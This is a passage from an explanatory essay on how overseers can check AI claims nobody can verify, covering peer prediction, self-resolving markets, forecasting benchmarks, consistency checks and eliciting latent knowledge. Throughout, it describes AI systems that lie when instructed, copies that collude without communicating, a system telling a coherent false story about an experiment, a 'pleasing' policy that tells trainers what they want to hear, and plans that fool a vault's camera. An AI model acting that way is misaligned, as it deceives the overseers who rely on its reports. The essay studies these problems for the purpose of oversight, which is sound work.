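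The type of question matters even more for someone checking claims about events. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Several models can each get independent evidence about the answer to a mathematics problem by working it out, but they cannot work out what happened in a laboratory on a particular day.

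Most of the deceptive models lied because the researchers had told them to. Weak experts again did well in a more realistic test, where ordinary training on human feedback had taught the deceptive model to mislead people. The same pattern appeared when the researchers mixed models from three families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, to check that high scores did not simply come from resembling the majority.

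Collusion remains the main limit. The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues call protection against coordinated deception an open problem. They tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, of 0.36 billion parameters, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. A weak expert may therefore partly protect against a deceptive majority, but this is not guaranteed.

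### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also pay traders when no outcome will be known. In the simplest version, the sponsor closes the market at some moment and pays traders according to the closing price. Traders could end up guessing what others will guess, as the economist John Maynard Keynes feared of stock markets, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest that they may simply try to answer the question. Traders have to coordinate on something, and the question is the only thing they can all expect one another to notice.

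A 2017 experiment compared self-resolving markets with ordinary ones by having six people bet on the share of black balls in hidden urns. For each of ten urns, three people traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share, and the other three traded in a self-resolving one. Traders learned the colour of a randomly drawn ball once a minute. The markets closed at a random time after the fifth draw, so nobody could be sure of placing the last bet. The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012 compared with 0.033.

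Nearly all of that difference came from one urn, for which the ordinary market closed at 72 percent when the true share was 28 percent. Without that urn, the average errors are about 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams consider the experiment too small for statistical conclusions. The instructions may also have helped, because they described the closing price as the market's judgment of the true probability. In interviews afterwards, only four of the six participants clearly explained the difference between the two kinds of market. One said it was unclear what to base a bet on other than the balls. The result is encouraging for a market in which everyone has some evidence and nobody wants a particular answer.

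In an ordinary market, if a manipulator who wants a particular answer pushes the price away from the truth, traders who know better can bet against them and profit once the outcome is known. If the closing price determines the payments instead, those traders may never profit, so they have less reason to correct the price.

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a version that is harder to manipulate. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, add what they know and state a probability. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the sponsor pays everyone else by comparing their reports with the final one. If a trader moves the probability from p to q and the final report is r, she receives

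r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is what she would expect to earn in an ordinary market if the event had probability r. Suppose she moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7. If the final report is 0.8, she earns 0.8 × 0.34 − 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.17. If the final report is 0.5, she loses about 0.09. The final report is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the last trader has seen everyone else's report and has information of her own.

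The flat fee exists because a trader may be able to mislead the next one. In an example from the paper, the market stands at 0.5 and a trader's evidence lowers her own estimate to 0.49. If her evidence had pointed the other way, it would have raised her estimate to 0.99. The next trader knows almost nothing. If the first trader's payment were based on the next report, she would score −0.69 for honestly reporting 0.49, but about −0.06 for claiming 0.99, because the next trader would believe her and repeat the claim. These scores leave out the subtraction for the previous price.

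Later traders with their own evidence gradually undo such a lie. If each has an independent clue that is right 80 percent of the time, then by the paper's formula 21 of them are enough to keep the final report the liar expects within one percentage point of her honest estimate, whatever she claims. If the clues are right only 60 percent of the time, it takes 149. The sponsor therefore pays a flat fee to at least the required number of traders at the end. To score an average of 40 traders and pay 21 the flat fee, the sponsor would set α to 1/61. Each trader then has about a 29 percent chance of receiving only the fee, but does not know in advance whether she will.

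The proof assumes that traders are rational and start with the same beliefs about how likely the event is and how it relates to each possible clue. It also assumes that their clues are independent once the truth is fixed. For example, if the sample glowed, one trader's mistake must not make another's more likely. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions for their guarantees, but the real outcome still determines what traders are paid, even if they violate those assumptions.

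Honest reporting is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, no trader after the first has a reason to deviate, though those later traders earn nothing. Traders can also swap yes and no, as in peer prediction. The paper contains proofs but no experiment, and Srinivasan and colleagues consider testing the mechanism the most important next step.

Random stopping reduces manipulation but does not remove it. If 10 of 100 traders are manipulators and the traders arrive in random order, there is a 10 percent chance that a manipulator makes the final report. This also changes what honest traders report. Suppose an honest final report would be 0.3 and a manipulator's would be 0.99. A trader who knows the odds does best by reporting the average final report she expects, which is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.37. Manipulators can do more damage if later traders mistake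 their reports for evidence.

The sponsor has some defences. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several final reports to make payments steadier, which would also reduce a single manipulator's influence. If the sponsor has enough people she trusts, she can put them last, which gives everyone before them a reason to be honest. The trusted people still need independent evidence about the event, since trustworthiness alone would not correct a false report.

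In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) instead settle the market on evidence that traders submit. A trader who adds good evidence without changing the price receives a payment that is largest when the market is most uncertain. In one illustration of their formula, evidence worth 0.69 when the price is 0.5 would be worth only 0.20 at 0.95. This could be useful if someone holds a backup that the chemist doesn't know about, but the market cannot settle if no evidence survives. Somebody also has to check the evidence, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of peer prediction do not carry over when the same people trade and verify. They propose a language model as the default checker, with traders staking money to dispute its decisions.

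### When every reporter is a copy of one model

The chemist could easily ask ten copies of an AI model to read Tuesday's raw file. Suppose each copy is right about such files 80 percent of the time, a glow was as likely as not beforehand, and all ten copies report a glow. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of a glow are 4^10 to 1, or more than a million to one. If they all make the same errors, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for a single copy.

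Peer prediction gives copies of a model the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as for agreeing on a right one. If the copies agree 96 percent of the time and give each of two answers equally often, a matching answer earns ln(0.96/0.5), or 0.65. A copy that corrects a mistake the others have made gets ln(0.04/0.5), or −2.53. Training on this score would teach models to keep their shared mistakes. A self-resolving market has the same weakness, because 21 later traders who all misread the file in the same way would not correct an error.

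Copies can also collude without communicating. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium compares an honest reporter with one that lies while everyone else tells the truth. A copy has little reason to expect that situation, because whatever leads it to lie will probably lead the others to lie too, apart from the randomness in how models choose words. The relevant rows of the table are therefore those in which both reporters behave alike, and in those rows honesty earns no more than a coordinated swap. Qiu and colleagues' lone deceivers were copies of the honest models, but they behaved differently because they had received different instructions. A tendency to deceive that arose in training would be present in every copy.

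Models from different developers are better reporters, though they may have learned the same errors from similar data. The chemist can measure how often they share errors by testing them on old files with known answers. If two models are each wrong on about 20 percent of files and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 percent. If both are wrong on about 12 percent, she should count their agreement as much weaker evidence. The test does not show whether they would also lie together about something that nobody can check.

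She can also give the reporters different evidence. One model reads the detector's file, another reads the lamp record and a third reads the analysis of the residue, and none sees the others' reports. Even copies of the same model will then share fewer errors, because a fault in the detector does not affect the residue. They would still share any bias towards reporting a discovery.

### When only one system saw the event

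None of this is possible if no trace survives and only the laboratory's AI system observed the glow. Other models can still answer the question, but their answers do not depend on whether the sample glowed. If the scorer accounts for this, the system's report does not help it predict those answers, so a true report and a lie both score zero. If the other models were given the system's report, they may repeat it, but their agreement then shows only that they relied on it.

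A self-resolving market can be worse than useless here, because it can reward the system for exaggerating. Suppose the system is 60 percent sure that the sample glowed and moves the market from 0.5 to 0.6. Later traders have no evidence to add, so the final report is also 0.6, and the system earns about 0.02. If it claims to be 95 percent sure and the later traders believe it, it earns about 0.49. It would earn the same for that claim even if it had seen no glow. Traders who understand the incentive will ignore the system, so the price will stay at 0.5 and the chemist will learn nothing. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every later trader has evidence of their own.

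For the next run, the chemist could have a model from another developer read a second detector without seeing the first model's report, and she could score each model's report against the other's. If she tests the pair on samples she knows will glow or stay dark, she can measure how often honest readings agree instead of assuming a figure such as 80 percent. The score would penalise either model for inventing a glow on its own, but not for reporting a glow when both detectors had picked up light from a lamp.

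## Testing a claim through forecasts and logical consistency

The chemist may never learn whether Tuesday's sample glowed, but she still has to decide whether to spend a month's budget on the compound. If the compound exists and gives off light, more evidence of it should turn up. She can write down forecasts of that evidence, wait for the results, and use them to revise her opinion of a claim she cannot check directly.

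### Deriving forecasts from a claim

She needs a rival explanation first, because an observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely otherwise. The laboratory's AI system reports that a short-lived compound produced the glow. The best rival she can think of is an impurity in the solvent. She lists what she might observe later, and estimates how likely each observation would be under either explanation. With invented numbers, her list might look like this:

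| Forecast | Chance if the compound glowed | Chance if an impurity glowed | Odds on the compound if it happens | Odds on the compound if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample made with the same solvent glows | 0.8 | 0.8 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The used acid contains a fragment that the compound would leave | 0.9 | 0.3 | Multiply by 3 | Divide by 7 |
| A fresh sample made with purer solvent glows | 0.6 | 0.2 | Multiply by 3 | Divide by 2 |
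| A close chemical relative glows in another laboratory | 0.3 | 0.1 | Multiply by 3 | Multiply by 0.78 |

Before anyone runs a test, she records the list and the exact wording that will decide each forecast. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, does something similar in public. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by three AI companies alongside those of experts, and shows which questions changed after the forecasts were made.

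If she starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the compound is responsible, the odds are 3 to 7. Each of the last three observations triples the odds if it happens. If all three happen, the odds rise to 9 to 7, then 27 to 7, then 81 to 7, and her probability rises from 30 percent to 56, 79 and 92 percent. If the acid does not contain the fragment, that result alone lowers her probability from 30 to about 6 percent.

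She learns nothing about the cause from the first forecast, because both explanations predict equally well that a fresh sample will glow. Her probability stays at 30 percent however many such samples glow, even though a glow would look like a successful replication.

The 92 percent figure depends on the three confirmations being independent under each explanation. If all three came from one contaminated instrument and were bound to agree, she should stop at 56 percent.

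A language model can help estimate the likelihoods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method in which the model rates how typical the evidence looks under each hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 10. The two ratings come from separate calls, so that a high rating for one hypothesis does not force a low rating for the other.

The calculation also leaves out explanations that nobody thought of. Suppose the impurity's starting probability should have been only 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 assigned to an unknown cause that predicts all three observations as well as the compound does. The same three confirmations would then raise the compound's probability to 71 percent instead of 92 percent. The scientists who designed the Viking experiments had the same problem.

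The AI system that made the claim should not choose the forecasts alone. It could pick observations that are likely no matter what caused the glow, or "predict" the result of an analysis of the acid that it had already run on Wednesday. A second system, rewarded for arguing that the impurity caused the glow, has a reason to propose tests that the compound explanation would fail.

### Claims that predict little or nothing

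Claims about how something works yield the most useful forecasts, because the same cause should operate again. If a drug halves readmissions, patients randomly assigned to it in a trial should return to hospital less often than those who are not. The trial should show no difference if earlier patients on the drug did better only because doctors gave it to healthier people. Forecasting that next year's patients on the drug will also do better would not distinguish these explanations if doctors keep choosing patients in the same way.

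Claims about a single event lead to fewer forecasts, and those forecasts depend on the event's lasting effects. If some program opens a file every week from the folder that the coding agent deleted, three months without a failure are good evidence that a duplicate exists. If the folder held the only copy of an old contract, it could be ten years before anyone needs it. If the supplier who supposedly refused every price below 40 euros accepts 38 next year, the claim may still be true, because costs could have fallen in the meantime. Nothing the chemist sees later will depend on whether the sample glowed for one second or two.

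Forecasts can only partly test claims about private data. The claim that 340 of 12,000 patients had a side effect implies a rate of 2.8 percent, which other hospitals can compare with their own, but a different rate elsewhere would not show that the count was wrong. There is nothing to forecast for the customer who had supposedly already decided to buy or for the jailed suspect.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

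The chemist could ask an AI system other than the laboratory's to estimate the probabilities in her list. Such systems improved quickly during 2026. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still had a modest lead over AI systems on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

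However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difference between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing human forecasts from 2024 with machines that keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

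The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series that compares people and AI systems more directly, because both answer the same new questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters form one team and the ten best bots another, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer 2026 round, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

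The best systems are therefore about as good as the best people on public questions that resolve within months. But many of those questions already have a market price that a system can start from, and the chemist's questions do not. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices that forecasters on the test can see. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than copying the price would have, and none scored clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. On the test's 100-point index, answering 50 percent to every question scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Those models lacked the search tools and elaborate software of the leading systems, so their scores understate what the best systems can do, but they are a reason not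 to assume that leaderboard scores apply to questions that no crowd has already forecast.

Asking several models adds less evidence than it seems to. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the 104 matches of a football tournament. The best model roughly matched the bookmakers, scoring 0.497 to their 0.498 on a scale where lower is better. But the models' probabilities had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. If seven models agree that an impurity would rarely leave the fragment, their agreement gives the chemist little more evidence than one model's answer would.

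### When outcomes leak into the test

Forecasts on ForecastBench and Metaculus cannot be scored until their questions resolve. Many researchers save time by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. But the outcomes may already be in the model's training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that a model told to forget later events does not answer as it would if it had never been trained on them.

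Later information can also leak into a test in subtler ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer the answer, because the question could only have been settled already if the answer was "no". At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known test set had resolved early in this way. Search engines also leak later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

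A little leakage can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that without leaked information, a model would give a probability of 0.4 to an event that did happen. Its error would be 0.6² = 0.36. If a partly remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result, assuming that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction of the way towards the outcome.

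Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual test for leakage does not work. It compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of memorised answers. They applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the cutoff. Four of the five looked contaminated, although none could have seen the answers. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their cutoff than about later months, which produces the same pattern as leakage. To distinguish leakage from this legitimate knowledge, a tester needs an outside reference, such as a similar model that cannot have seen the outcomes, or a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff.

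### What a good record supports

If a system gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance and 80 of them happen, the true rate for forecasts of that kind is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. More forecasts of the same kind would narrow that range, but they would not show how well the system makes other kinds of forecasts.

Each entry on the chemist's list needs a conditional forecast of how likely the fragment is if the compound glowed. AI systems have found such forecasts difficult. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on ordinary questions. But he reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement and would not guess whether current systems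 are better at such questions than an average intelligent person.

Questions about causes are even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to address this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there as many times as they like, which gives them the true effect to compare with the forecast. The real world may be harder in ways the game doesn't capture, so the game results will be only a first indication.

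Forecasters with a good overall record can still be poor at one subject. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. That miss alone proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty, but he also points to a long list of other forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Repeated errors in the same direction are a better reason than a single miss to distrust forecasters on that subject.

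A forecasting record also reflects how well a system judges public evidence, whereas the report of the glow is testimony about something only one system observed. A system that predicts elections well may still report its own observations dishonestly.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

If an AI system gives the laboratory's pump a 0.8 chance of failing by June, the chemist will probably have it serviced. The pump then keeps running and the forecast looks poor, though it may have been right about the pump before the service. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.8 without a service and 0.1 with one, and she orders a service whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher. No single forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast of 0.5 or higher leads to a service that lowers the true chance to 0.1, and any lower forecast leaves it at 0.8.

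In other cases, more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose laboratories will stockpile a solvent if they hear that a shortage is likely. A forecast of 0.95 sets off the stockpiling and makes a shortage 95 percent likely. A forecast of 0.3 does not prompt stockpiling, and the chance stays at 30 percent. Fluri and colleagues call such self-confirming forecasts fixed points. A forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule expects −0.20 from the first and −0.61 from the second, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. The rule that rewards honesty about the pump would therefore also reward a forecaster for causing a shortage.

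The chemist can avoid the problem for the tests in her list by keeping the forecasts sealed. If she knew that the system had predicted that the fragment would be found, she might repeat a failed analysis until it succeeded. With a 10 percent false positive rate, five analyses of acid that contained no fragment would produce at least one false positive 41 percent of the time. Everyone should agree beforehand on how many analyses to run, and a technician who has not seen the forecasts should run them.

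Sealing a forecast about the pump would defeat the forecast's purpose. She can instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming the pump is serviced and one assuming it is not, and score the one whose condition is met. As with conditional markets, the scores are easiest to interpret if she sometimes decides at random whether to service the pump.

### Catching contradictions

If a claim leads to no forecasts, an overseer can still ask related questions and check whether the answers contradict one another. Fluri and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for systems whose answers nobody can grade. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives a lower chance, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though nobody can tell which without further evidence.

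*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten rules of probability. Three apply directly to the chemist's list. In the table, A means that the compound produced the glow and B that the acid contains the fragment. Her numbers imply that B has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.48.

| Rule | What must hold | Consistent answers | Contradictory answers |
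|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 and 0.9, but 0.4 for both together |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.56 × 0.48 + 0.06 × 0.52 = 0.30 | 0.3 now, 0.6 if B and 0.4 if not B |

A system contradicts itself if either result of a test would make it believe a claim more strongly, because it should then believe the claim more strongly already. Likewise, if an observer can predict the direction of a model's successive updates from its initial belief, the model is responding to its own opinion as well as to evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this predictability to measure how far a model's reasoning entrenches its initial belief.

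Some contradictions matter more than others, so Paleka and colleagues measure each by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose the model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. If the event happens, the trader earns

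ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)),

and if it does not,

ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b).

The best guaranteed profit comes from the p that makes these two amounts equal, and it works out as

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whatever happens. If the two probabilities add to 1, the profit is zero. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057, because the difference between 1 and 11 percent matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 percent.

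### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Models did poorly on early consistency tests. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 1. GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of cases, compared with 52.6 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities, in 58.8 percent of the cases that tested it. The following year, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58 percent of the negation checks that Paleka and colleagues built from questions on forecasting sites.

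Paleka and colleagues also asked whether consistency could stand in for accuracy while the outcomes were unknown. They correlated the arbitrage measure with Brier scores across forecasters built on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A correlation of 1 would mean that consistency tracked accuracy perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it did not track accuracy at all.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
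|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "Either A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best on the first set of questions, and several other checks were of little use. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that the correlation exists partly because better models are better at both tasks. Such a correlation helps an overseer choose between models, but it does not show that a particular consistent answer is right.

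Their next experiment used a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or reliably more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

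Training for accuracy may work better than enforcing consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced the guaranteed profits available from betting against its inconsistencies, although nobody had trained it to be consistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger and more capable models revised their beliefs more coherently.

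Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) split the possible next-day returns on a stock into four ranges and asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of all 14 events that can be formed from those ranges. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting on any combination of the events at a model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.82, instead of 0.78, to the two together. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91, though only for this one type of question.

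They also found that irrelevant remarks made the answers less coherent, sometimes by a factor of ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" measurably affected the model they studied most closely. When that model received all 14 questions at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. An overseer who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, so that the system cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

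None of these checks requires a known outcome, so an overseer can apply them to claims about the distant future. Andrews and Sarkar applied them to forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Paleka and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can use it to score a model's consistency now and, from 2028, use the outcomes to check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

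### A false story that passes every check

A forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Other useless forecasters pass all ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Its forecasts are absurd but coherent, because coherence requires only that they fit some possible world, not necessarily the real one.

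A lie about the glow can be just as coherent as the truth. Suppose the sample stayed dark, but the laboratory's AI system decides to report a glow. It gives a 0.95 chance that the sample glowed, a 0.05 chance that it did not, a 0.8 chance that the compound was responsible if it glowed, and therefore a 0.76 chance that the sample glowed and the compound was responsible. An honest system that saw no glow might answer 0.05, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.04. Both sets of answers satisfy the rules exactly, and no trader could guarantee a profit against either. The system only has to change one fact about Tuesday and reason correctly from there to keep the lie consistent.

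Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This assumption is plausible for a long story with many details that the liar must invent, but much less so for a two-second event. If honest systems pass a set of checks 95 percent of the time and capable liars pass 90 percent of the time, a pass tells us little. For a system that starts with a 50 percent chance of being honest, a pass raises that chance only to 51 percent. A failure lowers it to 33 percent, but the failure may be due to carelessness rather than lying.

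Rewarding a model for passing consistency checks would make a pass less informative, since the model could learn to satisfy the rules without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose the questions, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training of this kind. In one of the 2023 tests, on a chess program, an adversarial search found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling. But such a search finds only contradictions, so it would miss a false story that is coherent.

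An overseer may only be able to check predictions about jailed suspects for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A court that saw this would have good reason to stop using the model. But a model that estimated every suspect's risk at twice its true value would pass this test, because it would still rank suspects in a sensible order. It would also keep people in jail who would not have offended again.

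## Whether honesty on checkable claims carries over to the rest

Suppose the chemist has compared 400 of the laboratory system's claims with raw files, backups and fresh samples, and all 400 were true. She cannot check its claim about whether Tuesday's sample glowed, but the record makes her inclined to believe it. That is reasonable if the system was right because it reports whatever it observes. If it was right because it expected her to check, the record shows only that it can pass checks.

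In 2020 Paul Christiano described when such an inference would hold. He calls information accessible if an overseer can get it from an AI system by checking or by transfer. She can use other accessible information to check, and being able to check once during training is enough. Transfer happens when the simplest model that gives her some accessible information also gives her something else. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year, because the simplest way to predict tomorrow correctly could be a simulation that works just as well over longer periods. Information she cannot get by any combination of checking and transfer is inaccessible.

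Christiano pairs accessible facts with related facts that may not be accessible. We can check what a bank statement shows, but may not be able to check how much money the customer really has. Similarly, we can find out whether a machine will break tomorrow, but hidden damage in one of its parts may be inaccessible. In the laboratory, the contents of the detector's file are accessible while the file survives, but once it is gone, the glow is accessible only by transfer.

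He thinks honesty on checkable claims does not reliably carry over to other claims. A model that predicts what a person will say may contain a detailed representation of the person's thoughts, but it can predict well without putting those thoughts into words. Describing them would take extra machinery, and training on predictions does not reward the model for developing it.

### Two policies that pass the same checks

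An overseer could try to train that machinery directly by asking the model all kinds of questions, rewarding correct answers where she can check them and plausible, consistent answers where she cannot. Christiano argues that this may produce the wrong policy, or rule for choosing answers.

The trainer wants a reporting policy, which works out what happened and states it, but she could instead get a pleasing policy, which works out what answer will satisfy her. On a checkable question, the true answer is the one that satisfies her, so both policies give it. On any other question, the pleasing policy gives the answer she will find most believable and keeps its story consistent. It therefore scores at least as well as the reporting policy on every question, and better whenever the truth looks wrong to her.

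The pleasing policy may also be simpler to learn. A model that already predicts people well only needs to replace each question with "Which answer would the trainer like best?" The reporting policy requires translating the model's internal representation into human language. Christiano expects a weak model to be bad at pleasing because it does not understand how the trainer will score it. He expects this protection to be gone by the time models reach roughly human ability.

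More checks of the same kind do not help the chemist tell the two policies apart. If she starts out thinking them equally likely, and either would pass every check, the odds are still even after the 400th. Her record does rule out a system that is careless or lies clumsily.

She can learn more from claims the checker got wrong. Suppose her assistants misjudged eight of the 400 claims at first, and later evidence corrected them. A reporting policy would have contradicted the assistants on those eight, while a perfect pleasing policy would have repeated their mistakes. A system that disagreed with the assistants and turned out to be right has therefore given evidence of honesty. But if the assistants' verdicts were also used as training rewards, training penalised the reporting policy eight times.

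### Ways out, and two replies

Christiano doubts that either debate or amplification would solve this by itself. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving those to AI assistants. Some of what a model learns resembles intuition, such as a sense that one tower of cards is steadier than another. The only support for it may be a good record of predictions. A debater would then have no argument to show a judge, and an assistant would have no smaller questions to answer, so neither procedure would bring out this kind of knowledge. Even so, Christiano thought amplification was the best concrete strategy available at the time.

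He suggested several ways out and trusted none of them fully. If weak models report straightforwardly, a developer could use each version to check a slightly stronger successor, in the hope of catching an abrupt switch to pleasing people. A developer could also train for less computation, since a model that aims to please has to find the truth and then decide what to say, but this may produce a less capable model. Hiding from the model how people will check it might work for a while, though he would rather rely on random choices that it cannot predict than on its failure to understand its situation. He doubted that requiring separate models to agree would work, and the peer-prediction experiments partly support this doubt. He was a little more hopeful that even a crude understanding of a model's internal workings might distinguish straightforward reporting from pleasing.

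A published review of the argument was more pessimistic. The reviewer suspected an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, so that any method of extracting the information would create a new weakness or drawback. Another reader objected to the examples, arguing that if a model's knowledge does not fit human concepts, people cannot name what they are missing. On this view, the first task should be to build systems that represent what people want to know. This objection is stronger for advanced science than for the chemist's question about the glow, which is in ordinary language.

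### A diamond that only the camera shows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem as a puzzle about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People mark the predicted videos in which the diamond looks safe, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. The search may find actions that make the camera show the diamond still in place when it is gone.

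To predict that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues also recommend installing many independent sensors, but they do not want to depend on the sensors, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them.

Their first attempt adds a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are certain what happened, for instance because a weak AI system operated the vault and any tampering was obvious. Two reporters would fit this training data perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the robber's bag".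 A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

| What happened | Is it in the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it in view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
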